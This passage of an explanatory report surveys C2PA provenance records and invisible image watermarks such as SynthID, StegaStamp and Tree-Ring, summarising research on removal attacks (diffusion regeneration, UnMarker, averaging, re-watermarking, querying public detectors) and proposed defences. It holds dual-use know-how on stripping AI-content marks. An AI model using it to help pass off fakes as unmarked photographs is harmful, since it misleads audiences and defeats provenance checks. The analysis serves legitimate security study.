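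Reliable recovery would disadvantage people with good reasons to delete a provenance record. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. If her details are in the record, she can protect herself today by stripping it from the file. That would no longer be enough if a hidden watermark linked the file to a stored copy of the record.

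### What changed during 2026

The standard gained features faster than it closed its security gaps. According to C2PA, version 2.3 added support for live video and plain text documents and made the edit history more specific. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

More companies can now read the records. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reported in May that the Gemini app had begun to check for C2PA data and that Google's search engine and Chrome would follow. The same month, IT Brief New Zealand described Meta's plan to use Content Credentials to label photos and videos taken with Pixel phones and shared on Instagram. That would be a change for Instagram, which seemed to ignore C2PA data in March. TikTok joined the C2PA coalition's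 steering committee in July, according to C2PA (2026), but Google, Meta and Microsoft were already on it when their platforms failed the Washington Post's test.

Platforms are also trying labeling methods that may not need provenance metadata. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X was testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-made. In December, Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) described Instagram as giving users more responsibility for labeling what they post. User labeling could help when honest people's files have lost their metadata, but people who post fakes to deceive others have little reason to label them.

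Indicator's second audit came before most of these changes, so its figures may understate how much the platforms label now. New laws in California and the European Union add pressure on them to label AI-generated images. But even a platform that reads all provenance metadata correctly will find none in a screenshot, so it has to rely on whatever signals remain in the pixels.

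## How regenerating an image removes a hidden watermark

Many hidden watermarks survive screenshots, compression and cropping, but they are much less likely to survive if an AI model redraws the whole picture. A redrawn image of the flooded station can show the same platform, water and sky, but the model has recalculated nearly every pixel value and tends to leave out patterns too faint for people to see.

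*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this regeneration attack and proved a limit on how well any detector can find the watermark afterwards. The attacker needs only the marked image, not the secret key, access to the detector, or knowledge of which watermark the image carries.

### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

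A program called an encoder first turns the picture into a list of numbers describing it. The attacker adds random noise to those numbers, and a generative model turns them back into a clean picture. A diffusion model suits this last step because it can start its usual denoising partway through, from a noisy version of an existing picture.

Noise hides the watermark before it hides the picture because the watermark is much weaker. Suppose the watermark brightens one spot on the platform by 1 level out of 255, while a shadow darkens it by 60. Noise that typically moves a value by 5 levels hides the watermark's change but barely affects the shadow. The model then restores the shadow and fills in natural-looking concrete without the extra level of brightness. The attacker has to add some noise, because otherwise the model returns the marked picture, but not so much that it covers the station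 too.

The encoder alone can remove some or all of the watermark. If the watermark is in the last binary digit of each pixel value, an encoder that drops that digit removes it completely. Neural encoders learn from natural images and mostly keep what such images contain, so they tend to weaken an artificial pattern. Zhao and colleagues also tried image-compression networks, which lose detail as they encode and need no added noise.

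Liang and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need a trained generator. Their attack takes an untrained network and trains it to reproduce the one marked image. Such a network learns broad shapes first and faint patterns last, so partway through training it can produce a good copy that doesn't yet contain the mark. The attacker saves copies along the way and keeps the best one that the detector doesn't flag. They report good image quality when the mark is faint, though not for StegaStamp.

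### The guarantee and its limits

Zhao and colleagues ask how well the best possible detector could do after a regeneration attack, even if it has the original picture and the key. The model rebuilds the picture from the noisy numbers alone, so it can't restore any information about the mark that the noise destroyed. They therefore only need to work out how well a detector could do with the noisy numbers themselves.

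Let $D$ be the distance between the encodings of the picture with and without its mark, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the reading along the line between the two encodings helps to tell them apart. In units of $s$, that reading follows a bell curve centred on 0 for the unmarked picture and on $D/s$ for the marked one. A detector with false-alarm rate $e$ has to set its threshold at $F^{-1}(1-e)$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function. It misses every marked picture whose reading falls below that threshold, so the share it misses is at least

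$$F\left(F^{-1}(1-e) - \frac{D}{s}\right).$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33. If $D/s = 1$, the average reading for marked pictures is 1.33 below the threshold, and the detector misses 91% of them.

| $D/s$ | Most that any detector can catch at a 1% false-alarm rate | At a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

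(The proof in the paper's appendix divides by $s^2$ where it should divide by $s$, but the theorem has the right form.)

A second theorem, on image quality, shows that a model that can rebuild an unmarked picture from its noisy encoding can usually also rebuild it from the marked picture's encoding, because the two encodings are so hard to tell apart. For example, at $D/s = 1$, a model that fails 0.01% of the time on the unmarked picture fails at most 2.7% of the time on the marked one.

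The guarantee is weaker in practice than the table suggests, because $D$ measures the watermark's effect across the whole image, while $s$ is the noise on each number. For example, if a watermark changes each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 picture by one level, then $D = \sqrt{786{,}432}$, or about 887 levels. An attacker adding noise directly to the pixels would need a standard deviation of 887 levels to bring $D/s$ down to 1. Colour values only run from 0 to 255, so that much noise would make the station unrecognisable. With noise of 10 levels, $D/s$ is about 89, and the theorem does not rule out a nearly perfect detector.

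The attacker therefore depends on the encoder to shrink $D$, but for neural encoders nobody knows a useful upper limit on $D$ in advance. Zhao and colleagues say that a designer could choose a pattern that such an encoder magnifies. The attacker can't measure $D$ either, because that takes both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, and the attacker has only the marked one. In one check on 500 photographs, Zhao and colleagues set the noise at 1.16 times their upper limit for $D$. The real detector did worse than the best performance the theorem allows, but they give no quality score for the pictures at that noise level.

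Attackers seem to succeed with much less noise than the theorem requires, probably because real detectors are much weaker than the ideal one. A real detector doesn't have the original picture, and the model's small changes to texture make the watermark even harder to detect. So the evidence that the attack works comes mainly from experiments.

### Tests on marks in the pixels

Zhao and colleagues attacked four watermarks that are added to finished images, using 500 photographs and 500 AI-made images, with detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate. They removed 98% of the marks made by one method, RivaGAN, while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio at 30 decibels or more, which means a typical error of at most 8 levels out of 255. The watermark itself had already caused an error of about 2 levels. The compression networks left blurrier pictures than the diffusion model but got better quality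 scores, because these scores barely penalise blur.

Removing the StegaStamp watermark took a lot of added noise. But even before any attack, its marked photographs scored only 28.5 decibels for similarity to the originals, lower than the RivaGAN pictures scored after removal. This fits the theory, since a stronger mark has a larger $D$.

In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison, with 26 attacks and a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They combined eight quality measures into one damage score, scaling each measure so that the least damaged tenth of all attacked images in the study scored below 0.1 and the most damaged tenth scored above 0.9. The table gives detection rates averaged over all the attack strengths they tried. StegaStamp is a post-hoc watermark, Stable Signature is the mark that Fernandez builds into a generator's decoder, and Tree-Ring is a semantic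 watermark.

| Treatment | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 99.8% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% | 1.20–1.22 |
| Compression network | 83% | 52% | 100% | 0.34–0.35 |
| One diffusion regeneration | 61% | 0.1% | 94% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Two in a row | 51% | 0.1% | 94% | 0.33–0.37 |
| Four in a row | 44% | 0% | 91% | 0.44–0.48 |

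Regenerating an image once damaged it only slightly more than ordinary JPEG compression, but it cut the detection rate for Stable Signature to the false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. This happens because Stable Signature's pattern comes from the generator's special decoder, and the attacker's model rebuilds the picture with a different one.

StegaStamp did far better, probably because its designers trained it to survive printing and photographing. Rotation was its weak point, cutting its detection rate to 36% at a damage score of 0.62. These results are from 2024 and used older image models, so they don't show how well StegaStamp would hold up against a current one.

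*Vanishing Watermarks*, from February 2026, reports much worse results for StegaStamp. After a diffusion model regenerated 500 watermarked photographs, decoding accuracy was 7.4% for StegaStamp, 12.8% for TrustMark (a watermark associated with Adobe) and 24.5% for VINE (whose designers trained it with AI editing in mind). The regenerated photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.8 decibels relative to the watermarked ones, which means a typical error of 6 or 7 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

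The 7.4% figure for StegaStamp can't be what the paper says it is, the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly. The paper calls 7.4% roughly chance level, but random guessing gets half the bits right. A decoder that got only 7.4% right would be very informative, because flipping its answers would recover 92.6% of the message. Perhaps the figure is the share of complete messages recovered. If so, it doesn't show how often a detector would still find the watermark, because a message with some wrong bits can match the key well enough to count as a detection.

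The paper also argues, correctly, that information about any watermark falls to zero as the noise increases. Information about the picture does too, so the attack works only if some level of noise removes the watermark while preserving the picture.

### Marks carried by the composition

A semantic watermark such as Tree-Ring can visibly change an image. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise, which leads the model to draw a different picture. Zhao and colleagues show two images, one watermarked and one not, made from a prompt for an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park. Both fit the prompt, but they are plainly different pictures. The distance $D$ between them is very large, even after encoding, so under the formula a detector could still catch nearly every watermarked image unless the attacker adds enough noise to change the composition too.

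In Zhao and colleagues' test, Tree-Ring's detector still caught 100% of one set of images and 99.8% of another after a diffusion regeneration, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They give no quality scores for those attacked images. *WAVES* disputes the conclusion that Tree-Ring is robust, reporting an average detection rate of 61% after one regeneration. Part of the gap may come from the test conditions, since *WAVES* used a 0.1% false-alarm rate and averaged over several noise levels, while Zhao and colleagues report one. But Tree-Ring's detection rate fell further after two and four regenerations, which suggests that a mark can be vulnerable to regeneration even when the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector for it.

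The tradeoff is that a semantic watermark can't be added to a photograph or an image that somebody has finished editing. It also changes the composition, but a person who asks for a flooded station never sees the version that the model would have drawn without the mark, so they can't miss it. If every image starts from noise with a similar pattern, though, the generator's output may become less varied.

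### Newer marks that survive many regenerations

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, present a semantic watermark that holds up much better. The generator mixes one fixed, secret noise pattern into the fresh random noise for each image:

$$n' = \sqrt{1-a}\,n + \sqrt{a}\,A$$

Here $n$ is the fresh noise, $A$ is the secret pattern, and $a$ is the strength of the mark, set at 0.5. The square roots keep the overall amount of noise about the same, so the generator still gets the kind of input it was trained on.

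The mark can therefore survive a lot of damage. The starting noise in the tests consists of 16,384 numbers. If a detector could read them exactly and compare them with $A$, a marked image would score about 90 standard deviations above a typical unmarked one. No detector can read them exactly from a finished picture, but an attacker still has to destroy nearly all of that signal to hide the mark.

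Kociszewski and colleagues found that running the generator backwards, as Tree-Ring's detector does, magnifies the effects of edits. Across 1,000 images, it increased the average gap between the original and edited versions from 103 to 117. They avoid this step by training a small network to recognise the mark in the encoded image. The network checks 5,000 images in two and a half minutes, compared with nearly two hours for GaussMarker, another semantic watermark.

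They then tested it against attacks not used to train the network. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. RingID extends Tree-Ring.

| Attack | TrustMark | RingID | GaussMarker | SERUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression network | 58% | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Light diffusion regeneration | 1% | 98% | 89% | 99.7% |
| Heavy diffusion regeneration | 1% | 33% | 10% | 89% |
| Two heavy regenerations | 1% | 25% | 10% | 91% |
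| Rebuilding from fresh noise | 1% | 78% | 91% | 99.6% |
| Last frame of a generated video | 23% | 40% | 41% | 58% |

Even a light regeneration reduced TrustMark's performance to chance, which supports the broad conclusion of *Vanishing Watermarks* about that mark. Stable Signature stayed at or below 3% under all of these attacks.

The most surprising result is in the fifth row, where the model starts from noise unrelated to the marked image and uses the image only to guide content and layout. SERUM's detector still found the mark almost every time, presumably because the guidance carried over the mark along with the layout. The attack in the last row did the most harm to SERUM. It uses a video generator to animate the picture and keeps only the final frame, after things in the picture have had time to move.

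Kociszewski and colleagues measured detection but not the quality of the attacked pictures, so the table doesn't show which pictures were still worth posting. For the diffusion regenerations, they shrank the pictures from 512 to 256 pixels a side, which discards three quarters of the pixels, and enlarged them afterwards. An attacker who works at full size would get a sharper picture, but the detection rate might also differ.

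SERUM's mark modestly reduces image quality. A standard score for how far a set of images departs from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 17.9 without a mark to 19.0 with SERUM's and 20.2 with GaussMarker's. A stronger setting of $a$ makes SERUM's mark easier to detect but raises the score further.

Training on everyday edits explains part of SERUM's success. When Kociszewski and colleagues trained the detector only on unedited images, it caught 52% after heavy regeneration, compared with 89% when edited images were included. The attacks in the table were general-purpose, not designed to defeat SERUM. An attacker who targets its signal or detector might do better.

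### Whether any mark can survive every attack

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an attacker with realistic computing power can remove any watermark without clearly harming quality. Their argument applies to both text and images. It also covers semantic watermarks, because it makes no assumption about how faint the mark is.

The attacker needs only a picture as good as the original, not the same picture. So they make a small random change, perhaps by having a weaker model repaint one patch, and a program grades the result. If the new picture is at least as good as the old one, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise they go back to the old one and try a different change.

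After enough accepted changes, the picture is in effect a random draw from all the good pictures the attacker could have reached, regardless of where they started. The changes also didn't depend on the secret key, so the detector should flag the final picture only as often as it flags any unmarked picture, which is the false-alarm rate $e$. A designer who wants few false alarms has to leave most good pictures unmarked, which gives the attacker many unmarked pictures to reach.

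In the basic version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about $(1-e)/2$, where $e$ is the false-alarm rate, or 49.5% when $e$ is 1%. The probability is halved because the theorem assumes only that the method works from pictures of at least median quality. If it works from nearly all pictures, the probability approaches $1-e$. The number of attempts is roughly proportional to $t/p$, where $t$ is the number of accepted changes needed before the result barely depends on the original picture and $p$ is the chance that a change preserves quality. If $t$ is 1,000 and one change in four preserves quality, the attacker needs roughly 4,000 attempts.

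One of the argument's two assumptions is that the attacker can grade pictures about as well as the generator can make them. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking work is usually easier than doing it, and they expect this to become truer as models improve. The assumption could fail if the grading program misses small flaws, which can accumulate over hundreds of changes. It is also harder to satisfy when the attacker needs a specific picture. A fake of a particular politician at a particular station has to keep the face and the building recognisable, so the grader must also check the likeness, and far fewer pictures will pass.

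The other assumption is that small changes can lead from any good picture to any other in a reasonable number of steps. Zhang and colleagues concede that this fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but they reply that a watermark needs many good answers too. That is true, but many good pictures don't guarantee a path between them. To move the station's platform from the left of the picture to the right by repainting small patches, the attacker would have to pass through pictures with half a platform on each side, and a competent grader would reject those. The attacker could therefore repaint every surface without changing the composition, which carries a semantic watermark. Larger changes might get around this, but fewer of them would preserve quality, so $p$ would fall.

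Even if a path exists, it may be very long. The theorem doesn't give a fixed value for $t$, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the argument, points out that the attacker has trouble knowing when to stop. A public detector would solve that problem.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two image watermarks, with 100 accepted changes per picture. They measured the chance that an unmarked picture would match the key as well as the attacked one did. For Stable Signature, the average chance rose from about 6 in a million to 5.9%. For an older mark that comes with Stable Diffusion, it rose from about 2 in 100,000 to 21%. At those averages, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would report no mark, though the mark may still have been detectable in some pictures.

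The pictures lost little quality. GPT-4 compared them before and after on a scale where −1 means a strong preference for the original and 0 means no strong preference either way. The average score was −0.09 for Stable Signature and −0.14 for the older mark. Some backgrounds and the shapes of some objects had changed, which the method allows. Neither watermark is semantic, so the experiment didn't test semantic watermarks, for which the second assumption looks weakest.

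Designers can still prove narrower kinds of security. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026) proves that attackers who query its watermark's detector can work out the secret transformation behind the mark only up to a random rotation. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker never tries to learn the secret. The proof also treats the watermark as undetectable after any change above a certain size, so an attacker who can change an image that much and keep its quality doesn't need the secret.

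## How attacks aim at the hidden signal or its detector

A regeneration attack redraws the whole picture to remove the watermark. Other attacks target the part of the picture that carries the signal, or the detector that reads it. How much they have to change the picture depends largely on what the attacker has: one marked picture, a large collection of them, knowledge of the marking method without its secret key, or a detector they can query.

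Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, measured how an attacker's access to the detector affects watermark removal. They marked 200 photographs with two recent neural-network watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal, and with Broken-Arrows, a method from 2008, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Attackers who could inspect the neural detectors' inner workings erased those marks with a typical error of about a quarter of a brightness level, which is less than the rounding in an image file. Attackers who had only the picture needed a typical error of at least 8 levels to erase any of the three marks.

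Broken-Arrows resisted attackers with access to its key or detector much better than the neural marks did. Even attackers with the secret key needed an error of about 2.5 levels to remove it. Attackers who could only get yes-or-no answers from the detector, with 2,000 queries per picture, needed errors roughly five times as large as they did for the neural marks. Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping and rotation, which modern methods usually handle, so the comparison doesn't show that the older method is better overall.

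### With only the marked picture

The best-known attack of this kind is UnMarker, presented at a security conference in 2025. It relies on the fact that any picture can be written as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shading and fast ones for fine texture. Each wave has a strength and a position. Kassis and Hengartner (2024) argue in *UnMarker* that a watermark has to be in the waves' strengths, because a detector must look for the same thing in every picture. The strengths follow a similar pattern in most natural pictures, while pixel values and the waves' positions, which determine where objects appear, vary too much.

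If watermarks are carried in the strengths of the different frequencies that make up an image, an attacker doesn't need to know a watermark's pattern to attack it. UnMarker disturbs these strengths as much as it can while using a visual similarity score to keep the result close to the marked image. It changes individual pixels to reach faint marks in the high frequencies, and whole neighbourhoods of pixels to reach semantic marks in the low frequencies. It also crops the image by 10%.

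Kassis and Hengartner tested their UnMarker attack on seven watermarks, using 100 images for each. Yu1, Yu2 and PTW mark images from GANs, an older type of generator, while HiDDeN adds its mark after an image is generated. The false-alarm rate was 2% for Tree-Ring and about 1% for the others.

| Watermark | Detected after the crop alone | After UnMarker without the crop | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
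| Yu1 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Yu2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDDeN | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| PTW | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 9% | 4% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 59% | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 98% | 40% |

UnMarker's crop matters more than the theory suggests. Against Tree-Ring, neither the crop nor the frequency changes achieved much alone. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) also found that UnMarker depends on the crop. UnMarker cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 18% with the crop, compared with 56% for redrawing the picture with GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o without it. The paper suggests that Tree-Ring's mark is unevenly spread across the picture.

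Kassis and Hengartner count a watermark as defeated once its detector flags fewer than half of the marked pictures, because a coin toss would flag half. However, a coin toss would also flag half of all real photographs, while StegaStamp's detector is still about 43 times as likely to flag a marked picture as an unmarked one after the attack. A flag therefore remains good evidence that a picture is marked, although the detector misses most marked pictures.

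Cleaning the attacked pictures with a diffusion model before detection was meant to rescue the semantic marks, but detection fell to 15% for StegaStamp and 16% for Tree-Ring. An attacker could presumably get the same result by combining the two methods.

Kassis and Hengartner score attacks on a scale of visual difference and treat 0.15 as the point at which changes start to show. UnMarker scored 0.08 on pictures watermarked with StegaStamp and 0.10 on those watermarked with Tree-Ring. Diffusion regeneration scored 0.36 and 0.32 and left nearly every mark detectable. However, *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, describes UnMarker's quality loss as noticeable. UnMarker takes up to five minutes per picture on a rented machine, which costs less than $3 per picture at the hourly price Kassis and Hengartner quote.

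The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on several companies' watermarks, including SynthID, which is not among the seven in the table. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) examines one possible defence, putting both kinds of watermark in the same image.

Learned removers rely on training instead of theory. In *Disentangle and Drop*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to split a picture into a structure that resembles a greyscale copy and a remainder that holds colour and faint residue. The watermark tends to end up in the remainder, so the network rebuilds the picture with almost none of it. The remover needs only the marked picture to run, but someone must first train it on pairs of marked and clean pictures.

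The attack used the same settings for all seven watermarks tested. Six of them carry messages, and an average of 40% of their bits were read incorrectly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The typical error in those pictures was about 9 levels. The seventh watermark, Tree-Ring, went undetected in 47% of pictures.

However, a detector may still find a watermark when 40% of its bits are wrong. Li and colleagues' remover left 62% of StegaStamp's bits correct. UnMarker left 61% correct, and the detector still found the watermark in 43% of the images UnMarker had altered.

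### With many marked pictures

If a company adds the same hidden pattern to every picture, an attacker can find it by averaging many of the pictures, much as Dekel and colleagues found the stock agencies' logos. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (Aistov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that recovered such patterns by averaging and then subtracted them. An attacker may also be able to use the recovered pattern to forge the mark on other pictures.

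Suppose brightness at one spot varies by about 60 levels from picture to picture, while the watermark always adds 1. The variation in an average of $N$ pictures is $60/\sqrt{N}$, so averaging 3,600 pictures reduces it to the size of the mark. The attacker may need fewer, since the pattern covers many pixels. Averaging recovers much less of a mark that changes with the picture's content or uses a different key each time.

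An attacker can also use a collection to train a stand-in detector, then find a change that fools the stand-in and hope it fools the real one. Kassis and Hengartner point out that this usually requires unmarked pictures from the same generator, and a company that marks everything doesn't release any. One version of the attack doesn't need unmarked pictures but requires 40 to 100 stand-ins.

### With the method but not its key

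Knowing the type of mark can be enough to choose a better attack. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes such an attack on marks in a diffusion model's starting noise. The attacker doesn't need the generator that made the picture, because they can use a different version of Stable Diffusion to work out which changes disturb the mark.

Re-watermarking needs even less skill. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) noticed that adding and removing a watermark are nearly the same task, since both make a small change that alters a detector's output, so they used watermarking programs as removal tools. For most post-hoc watermarks, the best attack was to apply the same method again with a new random message. For watermarks built into the generator, it was ZoDiac, which uses a diffusion model to add a ring pattern similar to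 Tree-Ring's to an existing picture.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify which watermark an image carries, using about 400 images for each of eight watermarks and about 400 unmarked ones. It was 95% accurate on similar images and 88% accurate on a different set. The table shows how often watermarks in that second set were detected after the attack the classifier chose, at a 1% false-alarm rate. For comparison, it also shows results for diffusion regeneration, adjusted to damage the images no more than the chosen attack did.

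| Original watermark | Detected after re-watermarking | After diffusion regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 8% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 26% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 98% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | 96% |
| ZoDiac | 46% | 98% |
| WAM | 86% | 35% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 100% |

Where applying the same method twice worked well, it did less than half the damage of the strongest regeneration attacks. The RoSteALS watermark remained detectable, but its message could not be read because only 75% of the bits were recovered correctly and its error correction needs about 90%. Losing the message would be enough to break a link to a stored provenance record.

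To use this attack, the attacker must be able to run the marking program. The programs in this study are public, but if a company keeps its program private, an attacker can't apply the same method a second time. Attacks that used a different method on post-hoc marks were mostly weaker. The attack also leaves a new, readable watermark in the picture, which suits somebody who wants to claim another person's work but is less useful for passing off a fake as an unmarked photograph.

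A public contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how well teams could remove watermarks with and without knowledge of the marking method. Entrants received 300 marked pictures in each of two tracks. In one track they knew the marking methods but not the keys, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers scored entries on the share of pictures still detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and on damage to the pictures, using eight quality measures.

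*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team won both tracks of the contest. In the track where teams did not know the watermarking methods, it left 4.3% of the marks detectable, with a damage score of 0.136 and an overall score of 0.143 (lower is better). In the track where teams knew the methods, it left 3.7% detectable, with a damage score of 0.153 and an overall score of 0.157. Another team did much worse when it knew the methods, leaving 12.7% of the marks detectable compared with 6.3% when it did not.

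The challenge's scores are weak evidence that attackers who know the watermarking method remove more, although Bulychev and colleagues cite the challenge for this claim. The two tracks used different watermarks, so the gap between their scores could reflect the watermarks as well as what the attackers knew. The known methods were variants of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which are hard to remove. Teams in the other track could still learn about the watermarks they faced. The winners sorted the images into four groups by visible traces in the pixels or frequencies, and entrants could check their scores up to five times a day.

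The winners' own methods are better evidence that knowing about the watermark helps an attacker. They knew that half the pictures carried a Tree-Ring variant, and they found that shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels disrupted the mark. For StegaStamp, they used a public copy to make 1,000 pairs of training pictures, then trained a remover in under two hours on one graphics processor.

### With a detector that answers questions

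People need a detector to check a picture for a hidden watermark, but a public detector also lets attackers test whether their removal worked. Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker for cases where companies let only trusted partners use their detectors. Anyone can now check pictures for SynthID, and Google has announced a service that would let software run these checks in bulk.

Publishing the detector program is the riskiest option. Gesny and Giboulot point out that modern neural detectors have no separate secret key, so anyone with the program has everything needed to erase the mark or copy it onto other pictures. An online service that answers only yes or no reveals much less. Gemini allows about ten checks a day, so the 2,000 checks in their test would take one account about 200 days.

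An attacker needs only one check to confirm that an attack worked, though, and a daily limit does little to prevent that. Suppose an attack leaves 43% of pictures detectable, as UnMarker did with StegaStamp. If the results are independent, an attacker who generates three versions of the flooded station, attacks each, and checks them has about a 92% chance of finding at least one clean version to post.

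A detector also helps attackers tune their methods. Aistov and colleagues based an attack on UnMarker's frequency argument, tested 20 variants against each of six watermarks, and kept the variant after which the detector found the mark least often. The attack removed or substantially weakened most of the marks, but Gaussian Shading, which spreads its mark throughout the starting noise, resisted it. This counts against the idea that one kind of frequency attack can remove every robust watermark.

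Even if the detector is private, an attacker can get some feedback by training a substitute. Bulychev and colleagues suggest using their classifier to confirm that a mark is gone, but it would be unreliable for this. It wrongly labeled as watermarked a third of the unmarked pictures in the second set and 93% of unmarked pictures from a newer generator.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026) assumes that attackers will have a detector and proposes a defence intended to make its answers useless to them. The defence builds on a watermark that hides a secret code in the signs, positive or negative, of the numbers in the starting noise. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell this noise from ordinary noise, however many pictures they collect. But an attacker who knows the method can concentrate on the numbers closest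 to zero, whose signs take the least change to flip.

An earlier defence used a secret rotation to mix all the numbers together, so that attackers no longer knew which changes would flip a sign. The new paper shows that an attacker with access to a detector can reconstruct this rotation by collecting enough changes that escape detection, because those changes have something in common. For noise of 16,384 numbers, the test used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics processors. Nobody could do that at ten checks a day, but a leaked detector or a service that allows bulk checks would make it possible. The rotation never changes, so recovering it once leaves every picture marked with it vulnerable.

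The proposed scheme keeps a fixed rotation but also applies a fresh one, different for each picture, to half of the numbers. The other half carries the information the detector needs to work out the fresh rotation. The detector reports a mark only if both halves pass, and the half with the fresh rotation tolerates fewer errors. When an attacker's change stops the detector from reporting a mark, that half has almost always failed, so the attacker learns only about a rotation that the company will never use again.

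The paper proves that attackers gain almost nothing over someone who adds random noise $\sqrt{2}$ times as strong. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ arises because attackers might learn to tell the two halves apart and put their whole change into one of them, but they still wouldn't know which direction to push within that half. The guarantee is only relative, because if random noise of that strength removes the mark, the attacker can remove it too.

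The proof assumes that the scheme's cryptographic parts are secure and that attackers make their changes in the starting noise. It does not cover flaws in how the detector estimates that noise from a finished picture. In tests on 100 pictures, the mark survived diffusion regeneration at three strengths, and the detector found it in 93% of pictures after fairly strong JPEG compression.

The proof also assumes that attackers send all their queries in one batch, before seeing any answers. According to the paper, attackers who adapt each query to the last answer could probably recover the fixed rotation too, though they would still need a vast number of queries. The proof also assumes that attackers receive the image whose watermark they want to remove only after they have finished querying. The proof therefore doesn't cover someone who edits a fake, checks it with a public detector, and repeats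 this until the detector finds no watermark.

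## How well the watermarks in commercial use survive

Most of the watermarks in the experiments so far are research methods with public code. SynthID is on far more images, but outsiders know much less about it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google's fullest technical account, describes how the watermark works, which edits it should survive and which attackers Google had in mind.

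### Google's claims for SynthID

Google confirms that SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that one neural network adds the mark to a finished picture and another detects it. Google chose this design so that a single detector could check the output of all its models, including future ones. Marks built into generators would require a different detector for each model, or one capable of recognizing them all. The cost of detection matters because Google expects platforms and search engines to end up checking most of what people share.

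The need to keep the mark invisible is the main limit on its strength. During development, team members who had learned what the marks tend to look like compared marked and unmarked versions of an image side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a score between 40% and 60%, close to guessing.

Gowal and colleagues list 30 edits that the watermark should survive in everyday use, including crops, rotations, flips, compression, noise, colour filters, and text or logos laid over the picture. They vary the strength of each edit within the range where the picture still looks decent and shows the same thing. They use one detection threshold for all the edits because a real service can't know which edit a picture has been through. However, they aim for high average performance over random edits, which a watermark can achieve even if one edit nearly always defeats it.

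Their claims about deliberate attacks are more modest. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to run at scale for people who can't see inside the detector. They report that the watermark withstood tests of weak regeneration, such as passing the picture through a compression network. They list diffusion models among the attacker's tools but don't claim the same robustness against them. They also made the pattern depend on the picture's content, which should make it harder to copy a mark to another picture.

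Google can update the detector at any time, but it can't fix a weakness in the watermarks on images that people have already downloaded.

The detector's decision rule avoids the coin-toss assumption behind the 48-bit example. Google can instead collect $n$ unmarked pictures and count how many give a reading at least as high as the picture in question. If $m$ of them do, the picture gets the score

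$$p = \frac{1 + m}{n + 1},$$

and the detector reports a mark only if $p$ is at or below the false-alarm rate it is allowed. The smallest possible score is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million takes about a million unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues also suggest letting the detector decline to answer when a reading is borderline. An attacker might then need only to push a picture into the borderline range, since a user who gets no answer can't show that the picture is AI-made.

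The published measurements are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It beat StegaStamp, TrustMark, Video Seal and other public marks on picture quality and on detection after everyday edits, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It holds 136 bits, of which about 38 are reliable at the earlier error rate of one bit in five. That is just enough to give a unique number to every item Google had marked by May 2026. These results don't show how well the version inside Gemini performs. Google has not released that version's detector, so outsiders have to upload pictures to Gemini and rely on its answers.

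### Five images that kept the mark and twenty that lost it

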